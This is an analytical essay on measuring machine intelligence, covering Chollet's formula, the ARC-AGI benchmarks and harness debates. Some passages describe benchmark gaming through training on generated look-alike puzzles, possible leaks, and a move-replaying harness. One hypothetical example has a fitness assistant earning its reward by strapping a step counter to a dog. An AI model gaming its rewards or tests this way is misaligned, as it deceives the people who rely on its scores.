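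The formula controls less strictly for teaching. Chollet notes that a better curriculum raises the intelligence a system displays. If two teams train identical programs and one team chooses better lessons, its program may score higher, even though the teachers account for the whole difference. P therefore includes what the designers built in but not the thought they put into choosing the training. Voss counted that thought as human intelligence in 2002.

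### Does the measure work?

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no program can compute H in every case. Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable estimate can even stay within a fixed distance of H.

He also shows that GD depends on the programming language used to measure the lengths. Suppose the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 100, which makes GD 0.01. In a language where every program had to begin with a million useless symbols, the fraction would be 1,000,001 over 1,000,100, or almost 1. The same task would then be rated nearly the hardest possible instead of nearly the easiest. Researchers could agree on one language with as little built in as possible, as Gurevich accepts, but they still couldn't compute H.

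Chollet did not claim that his definition of intelligence was the only true one. He suggested that researchers use a computable approximation, or avoid the calculation by comparing systems with similar priors. They would choose the tasks and a level of skill, and see which system reaches that level with the least experience. Gurevich also thinks the approach does not really need the formal theory. This seems right, but it means that researchers can use the formula to decide what to look for, not to calculate the designers' share of any real system.

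The result also depends on the tasks. A system that learns languages quickly and card games slowly will score higher than one with the opposite strengths only if people value languages more than card games. Chollet argues that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, including in people. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He therefore recommends measuring AI on tasks that matter to humans, and calls this human-centred view necessary. This is reasonable for anyone who wants human-like AI, but a different choice of tasks could rank the same systems differently.

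Evolution adds a further difficulty because it gave humans large priors of their own. If these count in full, much of a quick child's success at learning may be due to what she was born with. Chollet replies that a fair test should assume only knowledge that people have innately or acquire very early, and should list that knowledge. He relies on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology, which includes the ideas that objects persist, some objects pursue goals, small numbers can be added and compared, and things can be inside or outside each other. He also observes that people today handle situations their ancestors never met, so humans generalise well even if evolution is counted as their developer.

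Chollet does not want to deduct innate strategies for learning, since he considers them intelligence itself. But P counts anything in the untrained system that shortens the solution, including its method of learning. Chollet admits that the boundary between innate knowledge and innate learning strategies is partly subjective. The brain's machinery for navigation, for instance, could count as knowledge of the world or as a way of learning about it. The same uncertainty affects machines, since an engineer could build in facts about maps or a method that is very good at learning maps.

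### A rival approach

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees with Chollet that tests should examine how a system acquires skills, but he would track how the system's score changes with experience rather than divide by the system's priors. He also thinks comparing systems is more basic than giving them numbers. One system may adapt better than another in some environments and worse in others, and two systems built for different purposes may not be comparable at all. If researchers want a number, Wang suggests the percentage of comparable systems that a given system beats. This percentage will change as new systems appear.

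This avoids Chollet's uncomputable quantities but makes a different kind of cheating easier. A developer could hide a complete chess program inside a learner and have it use a little more of the program's skill after every game, so that it appeared to learn very fast. Chollet's formula would count the hidden program as priors, while Wang would have to catch it by testing the learner on many other subjects.

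Wang wants varied tests and doubts that any single one can show which system is more intelligent. He thought Chollet's test was too specific because it was entirely visual. A robot might have senses quite different from ours and still be highly intelligent.

### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet published that test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1), with his formula in 2019. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. In one puzzle a red shape moves until it touches a blue one, and in another a diagonal line bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker gets a new first grid and has to draw the second one exactly, including its size.

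People made most of the thousand puzzles by hand, and each has its own rule. Chollet published 800 and kept 200 secret so that developers could not solve them in advance and write the answers into a program. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols. With these choices he tried to keep priors and experience roughly equal for everyone, because he could not measure them. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved.

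Chollet admitted that he had not quantified how hard it was to generalise to the puzzles, or shown that success on them predicted success at anything else. He also worried that a thousand puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, and planned public competitions to find any.

The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner solved about 20% of the secret puzzles with a program that tried combinations of operations people had written. The program's skill came from prior knowledge that people had built into it, much as Deep Blue's came from IBM's engineers. Teams used similar methods for the next three years. Language models with only pre-training did badly, and still did in March 2026.

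In 2024, a learning method called test-time training made the difference. The network keeps adjusting its weights during the test, using the examples in the puzzle it has to solve. Systems using this method reached 53.5% in that year's competition. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 also made rapid progress.

Some of this progress may have come from weaknesses in the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these benchmarks, reports that most puzzles needed only one or two steps of reasoning, that the same types of rule recurred, and that a program with enough computing power could find many answers by brute force.

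### ARC-AGI-2

The Foundation, which Chollet set up with Mike Knoop to run the competitions, released a harder version in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes the aim as keeping the original's grids and basic knowledge but including fewer puzzles that near-trivial methods could solve. The new puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence. The Foundation tested them on more than 400 people without training and kept only the puzzles that at least two had solved. A typical puzzle took people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the old version.

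The best verified score on the new version rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026. GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the same as several of its rivals, so the older test no longer separates the best models.

The systems in between had different kinds of help. According to ARC Prize (2025), the best commercial model by itself, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% by December 2025. The company Poetiq had reached 54% by adding its own software to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at about $30 a puzzle. A team from Nvidia won that year's public competition by solving 24% with a much smaller model, at 20 cents a puzzle. The percentages alone do not show how much people contributed to each result.

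### Generated puzzles or better reasoning?

The Foundation believes that developers have found a way to obtain these scores through training data, even though the test puzzles are secret. A developer could ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them and check the solutions, and then train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. If the secret puzzles resemble the public ones, many of them would be close to puzzles the model had already practised. The model would then need much less adaptation during the test, even if no answers had leaked.

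This would be a sophisticated version of Chollet's table of game situations. It would also make the test's secrecy less effective, because developers could have prepared the model for nearly all puzzles of that kind without seeing the ones in the test.

The Foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received each grid as rows of numbers, and the instructions did not mention ARC or say what the numbers meant. Yet its written reasoning included the phrase "Target is Green (3)" and referred to 6 as magenta, matching the colours that ARC puzzles use for those numbers.

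This is good evidence that the model had met ARC puzzles in training. But hundreds of them have been public and much discussed since 2019, so a model that learns from the internet could have picked up the colours there. The phrase does not show that Google generated puzzles by the million, and knowing that 3 is green helps little in working out a new rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, say they cannot determine whether developers exposed models to ARC puzzles deliberately or by accident, or how much the exposure raised scores.

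The 2025 winning team's result is better evidence that the method can help, because the team openly used generated puzzles heavily. But it also used test-time training, and its 24% is far below 92.5%.

Another possible explanation is that the puzzles leaked. Commercial models are tested on a "semi-private" set, which the Foundation does not publish but has to send through the companies' systems. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that this carries some risk.

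The models may also have become better at reasoning, as the Foundation partly accepts. *ARC-AGI-3* describes current models as excelling at reasoning and cites progress on ARC-AGI-2 as confirmation, but a page later it explains how practice on similar puzzles could have inflated the results. Both claims can be true, since training on many puzzles might teach a model methods that also work elsewhere. The same period brought rapid progress in mathematics, including Astra's solutions to previously unsolved Erdős problems, which practice on coloured grids seems unlikely to explain.

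The Foundation argues that this reasoning still depends on how well a model knows the subject, whereas human reasoning does not. The contrast seems too strong, because a person who knows no chemistry also reasons badly about it. Chollet's measure depends on how much a system needs to learn before it can reason about something new. A person can solve most ARC puzzles after seeing three examples, without practising on a million others.

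Some small systems come closer to that. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts each puzzle with a new, random network of only 76,000 weights and trains it on that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles on ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes for each, but only 4% on ARC-AGI-2. It cannot have memorised other puzzles, because it was not trained on any. But its designers chose a network and a training method that suit grid puzzles, so priors may explain part of its success.

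A commercial model scores much higher than CompressARC, but its score is harder to interpret without knowing what it was trained on. Its developers could disclose how many grid puzzles they used in training and how closely these resembled the public ones. Testers can also change the kind of task so that earlier training is less useful, as the Foundation has done with the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

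## Does deep learning close the gap?

Nobody can calculate how much of a language model comes from its designers, but one can examine what people supply at each step of making one. Voss and Jovanović wrote in 2023 that language models were "extremely unlikely" to grow into AGI with minor enhancements, and other critics have since made similar arguments. Their case depends largely on what people still do for these models, and some of those contributions are much stronger evidence for it than others.

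### From text to training environments

Pre-training needs an enormous amount of human-written text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably cannot surpass them on many important subjects. They add that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have used up most of the human text that could improve a strong model, or soon will. David Silver had seen an alternative to imitation succeed when he led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo.

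A model may contain knowledge that nobody already had, because two books can together imply something that neither author noticed. Turing made this point about facts and their consequences. Most of the people who wrote the training text also had no part in designing the models. Somebody who explained on a forum in 2011 how to unblock a sink was not thinking of language models. Relying on this text makes models dependent on humanity, but it is weak evidence that their intelligence belongs to their engineers. Voss and Jovanović would themselves use language models to help give an AGI its general knowledge, so their AGI would depend on much the same text.

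Engineers also choose the architecture, or layout, of the network. The layout affects how efficiently a model does something, but it restricts what the model can do much less than Kriuk (2026) implies in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a book of argument rather than experiments. Kriuk says that choosing an architecture commits the system to a view of the world before it has seen any data. Most language models are transformers, which relate each token to the ones before it through a mechanism called attention. A transformer remains a transformer even when a problem is better suited to a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions), but a current model with access to a computer can write and run a program that builds one. Silver and Sutton also note that a language model can in principle carry out any algorithm, because it can write intermediate results into its context, the text it is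 working from, and read them back.

The objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve. In pre-training, it is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Goertzel objected that the most probable continuation is often neither true nor interesting, and he blamed this objective for ChatGPT's fabrications and its dullness. When he asked it for a beat poem in praise of failure, it produced neat rhyming stanzas. His objection was a good explanation of the faults of the 2023 models, but it explains little about where their abilities came from. The objective contains nothing about grammar, chemistry or chess. A model learns about these subjects because doing so improves its predictions.

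Engineers must then decide how far each adjustment moves the weights, how many examples go into each adjustment, when to stop and which saved version to keep. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty such decisions and sometimes several hundred. Published scores usually describe the version that came out of all this tuning, so readers do not see the work. He proposes an "adaptivity index" to expose it:

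α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of settings people must choose for each new task, h_max is the number a specialised, hand-tuned system needs, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialised system's. If the specialised system needs 50 settings, and a more adaptive one needs 5 and performs 95% as well, α is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

The index is easier to compute than Chollet's measure, but it gives choosing a whole architecture the same weight as choosing one number. Kriuk admits that developers could improve their score by turning settings into fixed constants, even though people would still have chosen the values. He also counts the choice of a prompt template as a setting, a standard under which explaining a job to a new employee would count as tuning.

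Ashby's way of counting suggests that these settings add little knowledge to the network. Picking the best of 1,024 training runs supplies only as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, which is far too little to specify French. Those answers may still decide whether the network learns anything. The tuning therefore gives little reason to think that engineers put the knowledge in, though it is good evidence that the model could not have developed without them.

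Kriuk also argues that models have become more dependent on people as they have grown, since building and running a leading model in 2026 takes far more people than a narrow one took in 2016. He gives no figures, and he compares the number of people behind each model without accounting for how many narrow systems a leading model might replace. For example, if 2,000 people build one model that replaces a thousand narrow systems that each needed five people, the total number of people needed falls from 5,000 to 2,000.

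After pre-training, developers train the model on people's ratings of its replies. Silver and Sutton call these ratings "prejudgement", because the rater decides whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. If experts rate cake recipes only by reading them, and nobody bakes and eats the cakes, the model cannot learn that an odd-looking recipe is delicious. Turing's experimenter had the same weakness, and the critics' inference is strong here, though it applies less to work that people can judge well but could not have produced.

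For reasoning models, developers also assemble problems with checkable answers and simulated workplaces where a program can test the result. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that such practice requires the model to be able to start again, make many attempts and get a reward. People often do much of the work beforehand. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking a competition answer is trivial with an answer key, but somebody had to write the key. He contrasts this with the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes years to test even though anyone can propose it in a moment.

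The verifiers are the critics' best evidence that people still do some of the work, but they are weaker evidence that the models' solutions come from people. A verifier can check a solution without containing it, as Astra's proofs showed.

### Who checks what the system knows?

Sutton (2001) worried about this division of work long before language models. He complained in a note that AI had neglected its essential objective, which was to make the system responsible for itself. He said researchers praised programs that worked because their designers had seen how to solve a particular problem. Sutton insisted that "it matters how the system was made" because a program that people must tune by hand cannot grow beyond what a few programmers can keep in their heads.

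Three days later, Sutton's *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) turned the complaint into a principle: a system can create and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. Otherwise, a person has to notice and correct the errors.

A system may pass this test at one level and fail it at another. Deep Blue could check its choice of move by searching, but it could not check its hand-tuned scoring function. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, also improved its own scoring function. Both programs could take the rules of their game for granted, but someone deciding whether to carry a bagel to Leslie's office does not know whether Leslie will be there. Sutton thought AI systems almost never checked such assumptions about the world.

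Sutton's harshest criticism was of big databases of hand-written facts such as CYC, which Lenat started after Eurisko. Their builders could enter "Birds have wings", but the system had no way to check whether this was true. In another note that week, Sutton (2001) explained that it is easy to write that there is a book on the table, but checking it is difficult because it involves what the book looks like and how it feels to pick it up.

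Sutton concluded that nobody would be able to build very large knowledge systems while people had to catch the mistakes. Language models have partly refuted him, since they hold far more knowledge than any team could check, and nobody entered it fact by fact. But they are unreliable, as he expected such systems to be, and his principle helps to explain why. Pre-training checks every prediction against the next word, so it thoroughly tests whether people write that birds have wings, but not whether birds have them. The model usually learns the truth where people write it, but it can also learn the myths they repeat.

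A verifier such as Lean fills this gap for mathematics, but nobody has anything like Lean for most of what a model learns. This is a stronger objection than the fact that people wrote Lean. A model that uses Lean still seems to do its own checking, just as a cook who uses a thermometer checks the roast herself even though she did not make the thermometer.

### The Bitter Lesson and learning from experience

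Supporters of deep learning often quote *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) against people who want to build more structure into machines. Sutton preferred general methods and more computation because he had several times seen researchers build in their knowledge and make progress at first, then level off. In a US government speech recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, some teams programmed in what they knew about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that used much less of this knowledge and much more computation.

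Language models seem to fit Sutton's lesson in one respect, since they replaced decades of hand-written grammar with a simple objective and a huge amount of computing. But Sutton ends the essay by asking for "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A critic can say that a network trained on human writing is what Sutton did not want, because it contains what people have already discovered.

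Sutton agrees with both sides. He says in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, that language models are a positive example of the lesson because they used so much computation, and a negative one because the supply of human text eventually limits them. He and his former student Khurram Javed were starting a company, Oak Lab, to build machines that learn continually. They had talked to their hosts about investment that day, so they had a reason to stress what existing models lack.

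The interviewers asked whether developers could overcome the shortage by generating artificial data. Javed replied that people would still have to decide which data was worth generating. He asked who would produce the data if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on holiday. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. A drone that learns from its own flights could start practising at once, but a team that relies on artificial data would first need experts to work out what the echoes should be like. One interviewer pointed out that self-driving cars had learned largely in simulators. Javed answered that engineers had built those simulators and kept correcting them.

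The holiday is a good test of whether a model can develop independently, but it can underrate the model's ability, because a model that is unlikely to improve may still be very good at what it does.

Silver and Sutton want experience to replace human text as the main source of learning. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million using a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though people translated the competition problems into formal language for it.

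"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that without contact with the world, a model trained on text would be stuck with the errors of its own period. An agent that had learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained the motion of objects by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. To get from one to the other, people had to make predictions, run experiments and change their minds, because studying the older ideas more closely was not enough.

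This argument is convincing about physics, but it applies less clearly to current models, which can run code, read instruments and observe the results. It mainly counts against training a model on text alone. Silver made the same complaint in a talk that Physics World covered, where he said that giving AI the knowledge people already have does not settle how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

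Learning from experience does not remove the designers either. Silver and Sutton suggest "grounded" rewards, which come from measurements rather than a rater's opinion. For example, a fitness assistant's reward might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The assistant could then discover good advice that no trainer would have approved, but it could also discover that strapping the step counter to a dog increases its reward. Silver and Sutton expect users to correct such failures with feedback, so that a little human data guides a lot of independent learning. That is much less work than writing out the answers, but someone still has to notice the failures.

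### General ability or broader narrow ability?

Kriuk says that scale turns narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence" but does not close the gap. He accepts that large models cover a wide range of tasks and calls scale "triumphant" in this respect. He objects that people still adapt the model to a new task, by choosing prompts, examples or further training, and that the model never changes its own structure.

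The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* claims more specifically that reasoning models can automate work in any domain if the underlying model knows enough about the domain and the domain provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. People have to collect the knowledge and build the verifiers, which is expensive, so the models "remain bottlenecked by human intelligence". But the paper credits the models with some ability to adapt to new problems, and mentions one that found a new result in quantum physics.

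If these critics are right, a model should do badly on whatever its training did not cover. The best-known evidence against them is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly 34% of the time without examples and 80% of the time after seeing several solved sums. Its developers searched the training text for 2,000 of the problems and found only 17, so it had not memorised most of the answers. GPT-3 gained the ability to learn from examples by being trained to predict text, without anyone programming it to do so.

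Addition was hardly new to GPT-3, however, because it was trained on text from the internet, and the examples may mostly have indicated which task to perform. Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in eastern Indonesia, is a better test because almost none of it is online. In 2024, Google put a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences into the prompt of its Gemini 1.5 model, and reported that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

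In a 2025 study, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the grammatical explanations in such a book from the translated example sentences and found that nearly all the benefit to models came from the sentences. The models were learning something new, but more by matching examples than by following an explanation as a student of the language might. This supports Kriuk's critics on whether the model can adapt, though his view of how it adapts remains partly defensible.

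In-context learning also weakens Kriuk's point that people do the adapting. Someone can paste a Kalamang grammar book into a prompt without knowing the language. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier kind of system, a game-playing network that fell to chance level when researchers changed the task within the same game. People had to retrain such a system, whereas a language model may need only a paragraph in its prompt to adapt to a new task.

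The evidence on verifiers is more mixed. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without examples of human reasoning at that stage. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it began to write longer solutions and go back over its steps. DeepSeek had rewarded correct answers and a required format, but had not told the model to re-examine its work.

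Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested that year whether training of this kind adds new ability, giving models up to several hundred attempts at each problem before and after the training. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved at least as many problems and often more. The training seemed to make the models reliably find solutions they could already find occasionally, which fits the Foundation's view that reasoning depends on what the underlying model knows. This result is harder to extend to the models of late 2026. A model that solves an open mathematical problem may be combining familiar steps, but its initial knowledge did not include the solution.

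Training a model in a checkable subject can improve its performance in other subjects, but this depends on the training method. Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 reasoning models in 2025 and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little in other areas. They then trained the same 14-billion-weight model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over to other subjects, while copying worked solutions often damaged the model's general abilities. The Foundation is therefore right that a high score in mathematics does not guarantee competence in subjects without a verifier.

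The Foundation's claim that models have "limited ability to cover novel domains" has held up less well. In March 2026, no leading model scored even 1% on the Foundation's new interactive games, which come without instructions. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on them with the Foundation's standard set-up.

### Learning after release

Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they release it. Sutton finds it absurd to claim expert ability for something that "doesn't learn at all anymore". In-context learning is a partial answer, but the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless somebody supplies the information again.

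Companies have a good reason to keep the weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of changing a released model is the loss of certification, not the computing time. Benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, and they stop applying when the weights change. A hospital that has spent six months approving a model would not want it to change soon afterward. Fixed weights therefore do not, by themselves, show that a network cannot keep learning.

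Neural networks also have a technical problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what they learned before. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by teaching small Qwen3 models twenty invented facts one after another, so that each fact went into weights the earlier facts had already changed. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

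The questions tested whether the model could both repeat a fact and apply it. One question was whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. An answer that said only that the metal melts in the cold counted as correct under lenient marking but not strict marking.

They compared several ways of teaching. The simplest repeated the fact in two fixed formats. Another used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. In a third approach, called distillation, a "teacher" copy of the model had the fact in its prompt, and the "student" learned to make the same predictions without it. After the twentieth fact, the main test used strict marking on the first nineteen:

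| How the model learned each fact | Correct on earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation, using answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Distillation, using answers the student wrote | 27% or 31%, depending on the version |
| Varied examples | 46% |

The original model scored 91% when the relevant fact was in its prompt. The marking was lenient, so that score exaggerates the gap, but putting a fact in the prompt clearly worked better than putting it in the weights.

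Oddly, how well the model remembered the first fact depended on how it learned the later ones. If the next ten facts came as varied examples, it answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact correctly, regardless of how it had learned that fact. If they came as repeated statements, it answered 8% or 9% correctly. Forgetting was also less complete than it looked. In 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it still assigned the original statement a higher probability than before it learned the fact. Typically, 69% of the initial increase remained.

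These were small models, and most of the facts contradicted what they had already learned, which probably made learning harder. The experiment is still a fair warning, because twenty facts are very few, and we would expect an employee to remember more than half of them at the end of a month.

Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning speed, so that most hardly change when a new example arrives, and keep adding random units so that the network always has some available for learning new things. He and his colleagues published a method for adding such units in *Nature*. But Javed concedes that developers could not just apply these algorithms to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch. Sutton hopes to show the full approach working within a couple of years.

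A few products already update their weights. Javed cites Cursor's code-completion model, which he understands to be retrained in large batches on data from many users. Large batches reduce forgetting, but they suit a shared model better than a personal one. If one user wants to teach the shared model something unusual, everyone else's data can outweigh theirs.

### The criticisms of 2023 in late 2026

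Voss and Jovanović wrote that language models "fundamentally lack robust reasoning" because they work with correlations. That was a reasonable description of GPT-4. Goertzel recalls that in June 2023, GPT-4 could not find a whole number n that makes the statement "if n is prime, then every positive whole number is prime" true. Any number that is not prime, such as 4, works because a false condition makes the whole statement true. By September, GPT-4 with a tool for running code found a correct answer.

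Goertzel argued that if each step of an argument has some chance of being nonsense, a long argument will probably fail. At 95% reliability per step, an argument of 20 steps is sound 36% of the time, and one of 100 steps less than 1% of the time. He thought no variation on the transformer would reach the level of research. But the calculation assumes that nobody catches the bad steps. If a model can check each step and retry the bad ones, it needs about 105 attempts on average to get through 100 steps. Models have now produced research-level proofs, so his criticism no longer holds for mathematics, although his claim about transformers could survive if the newest models use a different architecture, which companies do not fully disclose. His arithmetic still applies in subjects where nobody can check the steps.

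The complaint that models make things up also still applies, though in a weaker form. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that common tests encourage it. A model that guesses on a question with four options will be right a quarter of the time, while one that answers "I don't know" gets no credit, so developers who select for high scores end up favoring guessing. If this is right, some of the unreliability comes from how people mark the tests and not from neural networks themselves. Mathematicians still wanted a Lean proof before they trusted the results of 2026, and most users have no equivalent way to check an answer.

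Voss and Jovanović were right about catastrophic forgetting, at least for the small models that O'Neill and colleagues tested. They were only half right that a model's knowledge is "non-adaptive", because models can now learn a good deal from their prompts. They asked for learning that happens in real time and lasts, and most released models still do not learn this way in their weights. Products that remember a user from one week to the next usually save notes and put them back into the prompt.

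## Can systems adapt without human-built software around the model?

The software that saves such notes and puts them back into the prompt is part of a harness, the software around a model that handles its memory, tools, observations and calls. A language model only takes in text (or images) and produces text, and nothing carries over from one call to the next unless it is sent again. To play a game, the model needs a program that describes the screen, turns its reply into a key press and includes a record of earlier events in each new prompt.

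People usually write this program, and they can build a lot of their own thinking into it. Suppose one harness for an unfamiliar game gives the model only the colour of each square, while another marks the walls, lists the exits and finds the shortest route. The model will play much better with the second harness, but mostly because an engineer has already worked out that the game is a maze. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, argue that if an engineer has to study the failures and redesign the software for every new task, the engineer is the one who is learning. Voss and Jovanović would call the engineer's contribution external intelligence.

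### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. It tests whether a system can adapt without human-built software around the model. The benchmark consists of 135 games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win.

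In one game, small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours should match a certain colour and which should not. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and later levels add controls that change several tiles at once. The player has to discover all of this by trial and error.

The games use no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games differed enough, the Foundation looked for a single program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If one existed, the games were probably too similar. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two finished. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

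The Foundation published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and reserves the last 55 for its competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, so scores on the two sets are not comparable.

The Foundation scores each level an agent finishes by dividing the number of actions a typical successful human takes by the number the agent takes, then squaring the result. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action. If the human needs 20 actions and the agent 40, the level scores (20/40)², or 0.25. The Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions, when finishing the level would earn only 0.04.

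Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so an agent that matches the human on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%. An agent that scores 50% overall may have won every game rather than half of them, but used about 1.4 times as many actions as the human.

### Why the official leaderboard excludes some harnesses

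The Foundation keeps harnesses made for these games off its official leaderboard. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark is not meant to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for it. To illustrate the danger, the Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

The Foundation also hired researchers to build more general harnesses, giving them access to only three public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Foundation concluded that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to new ones. The example is weaker evidence for this than the Foundation suggests, because neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with. The harness worked on one new game and failed on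 the other, so it can help with new games, but not reliably.

Even if harnesses are excluded, a company could still prepare its model by training it on invented games of the same kind, as the Foundation believes happened with the grid puzzles. The Foundation counts this as overfitting too, but such training is much harder to detect than a harness.

This came up in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record. The Foundation attributed the gain to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public, and that the model had improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. Ning thought this was consistent with training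 on similar games, but his test cannot show what Anthropic's training data contained.

### What a model remembers between moves

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. The Foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later examined 160 replays of two newer models that did no better. The models often recognized what a key did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth move that a key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key dipped the container in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern. The Foundation's staff thought the models failed because they could not turn such observations into an understanding of the game.

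OpenAI later found that the official harness had contributed to the low score of its model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, and once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest moves. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

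OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when researchers switched on two settings that the company uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, called compaction, replaces a long history with a summary. Sol also produced only about a sixth as much text with the settings on. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

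Sol's official score on the semi-private games was 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's new score of 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private games, which are harder. OpenAI obviously wanted a better score, but its explanation is plausible, since few people could learn a game if they forgot their reasoning after every move.

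Chollet accepted much of the argument. He said, according to The Decoder, that harnesses made for the benchmark were still not allowed, but that general settings were acceptable if they were available to any customer and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation now reports results from two setups. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the model company's memory features, which preserve reasoning and compress long histories but contain no knowledge of the games.

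In September 2026, the Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without it at maximum effort. With no reasoning effort, there is presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so the summaries may account for much of the difference.

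At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The Foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warned against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports had done, because the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. The harness cannot explain this remaining eightfold difference.

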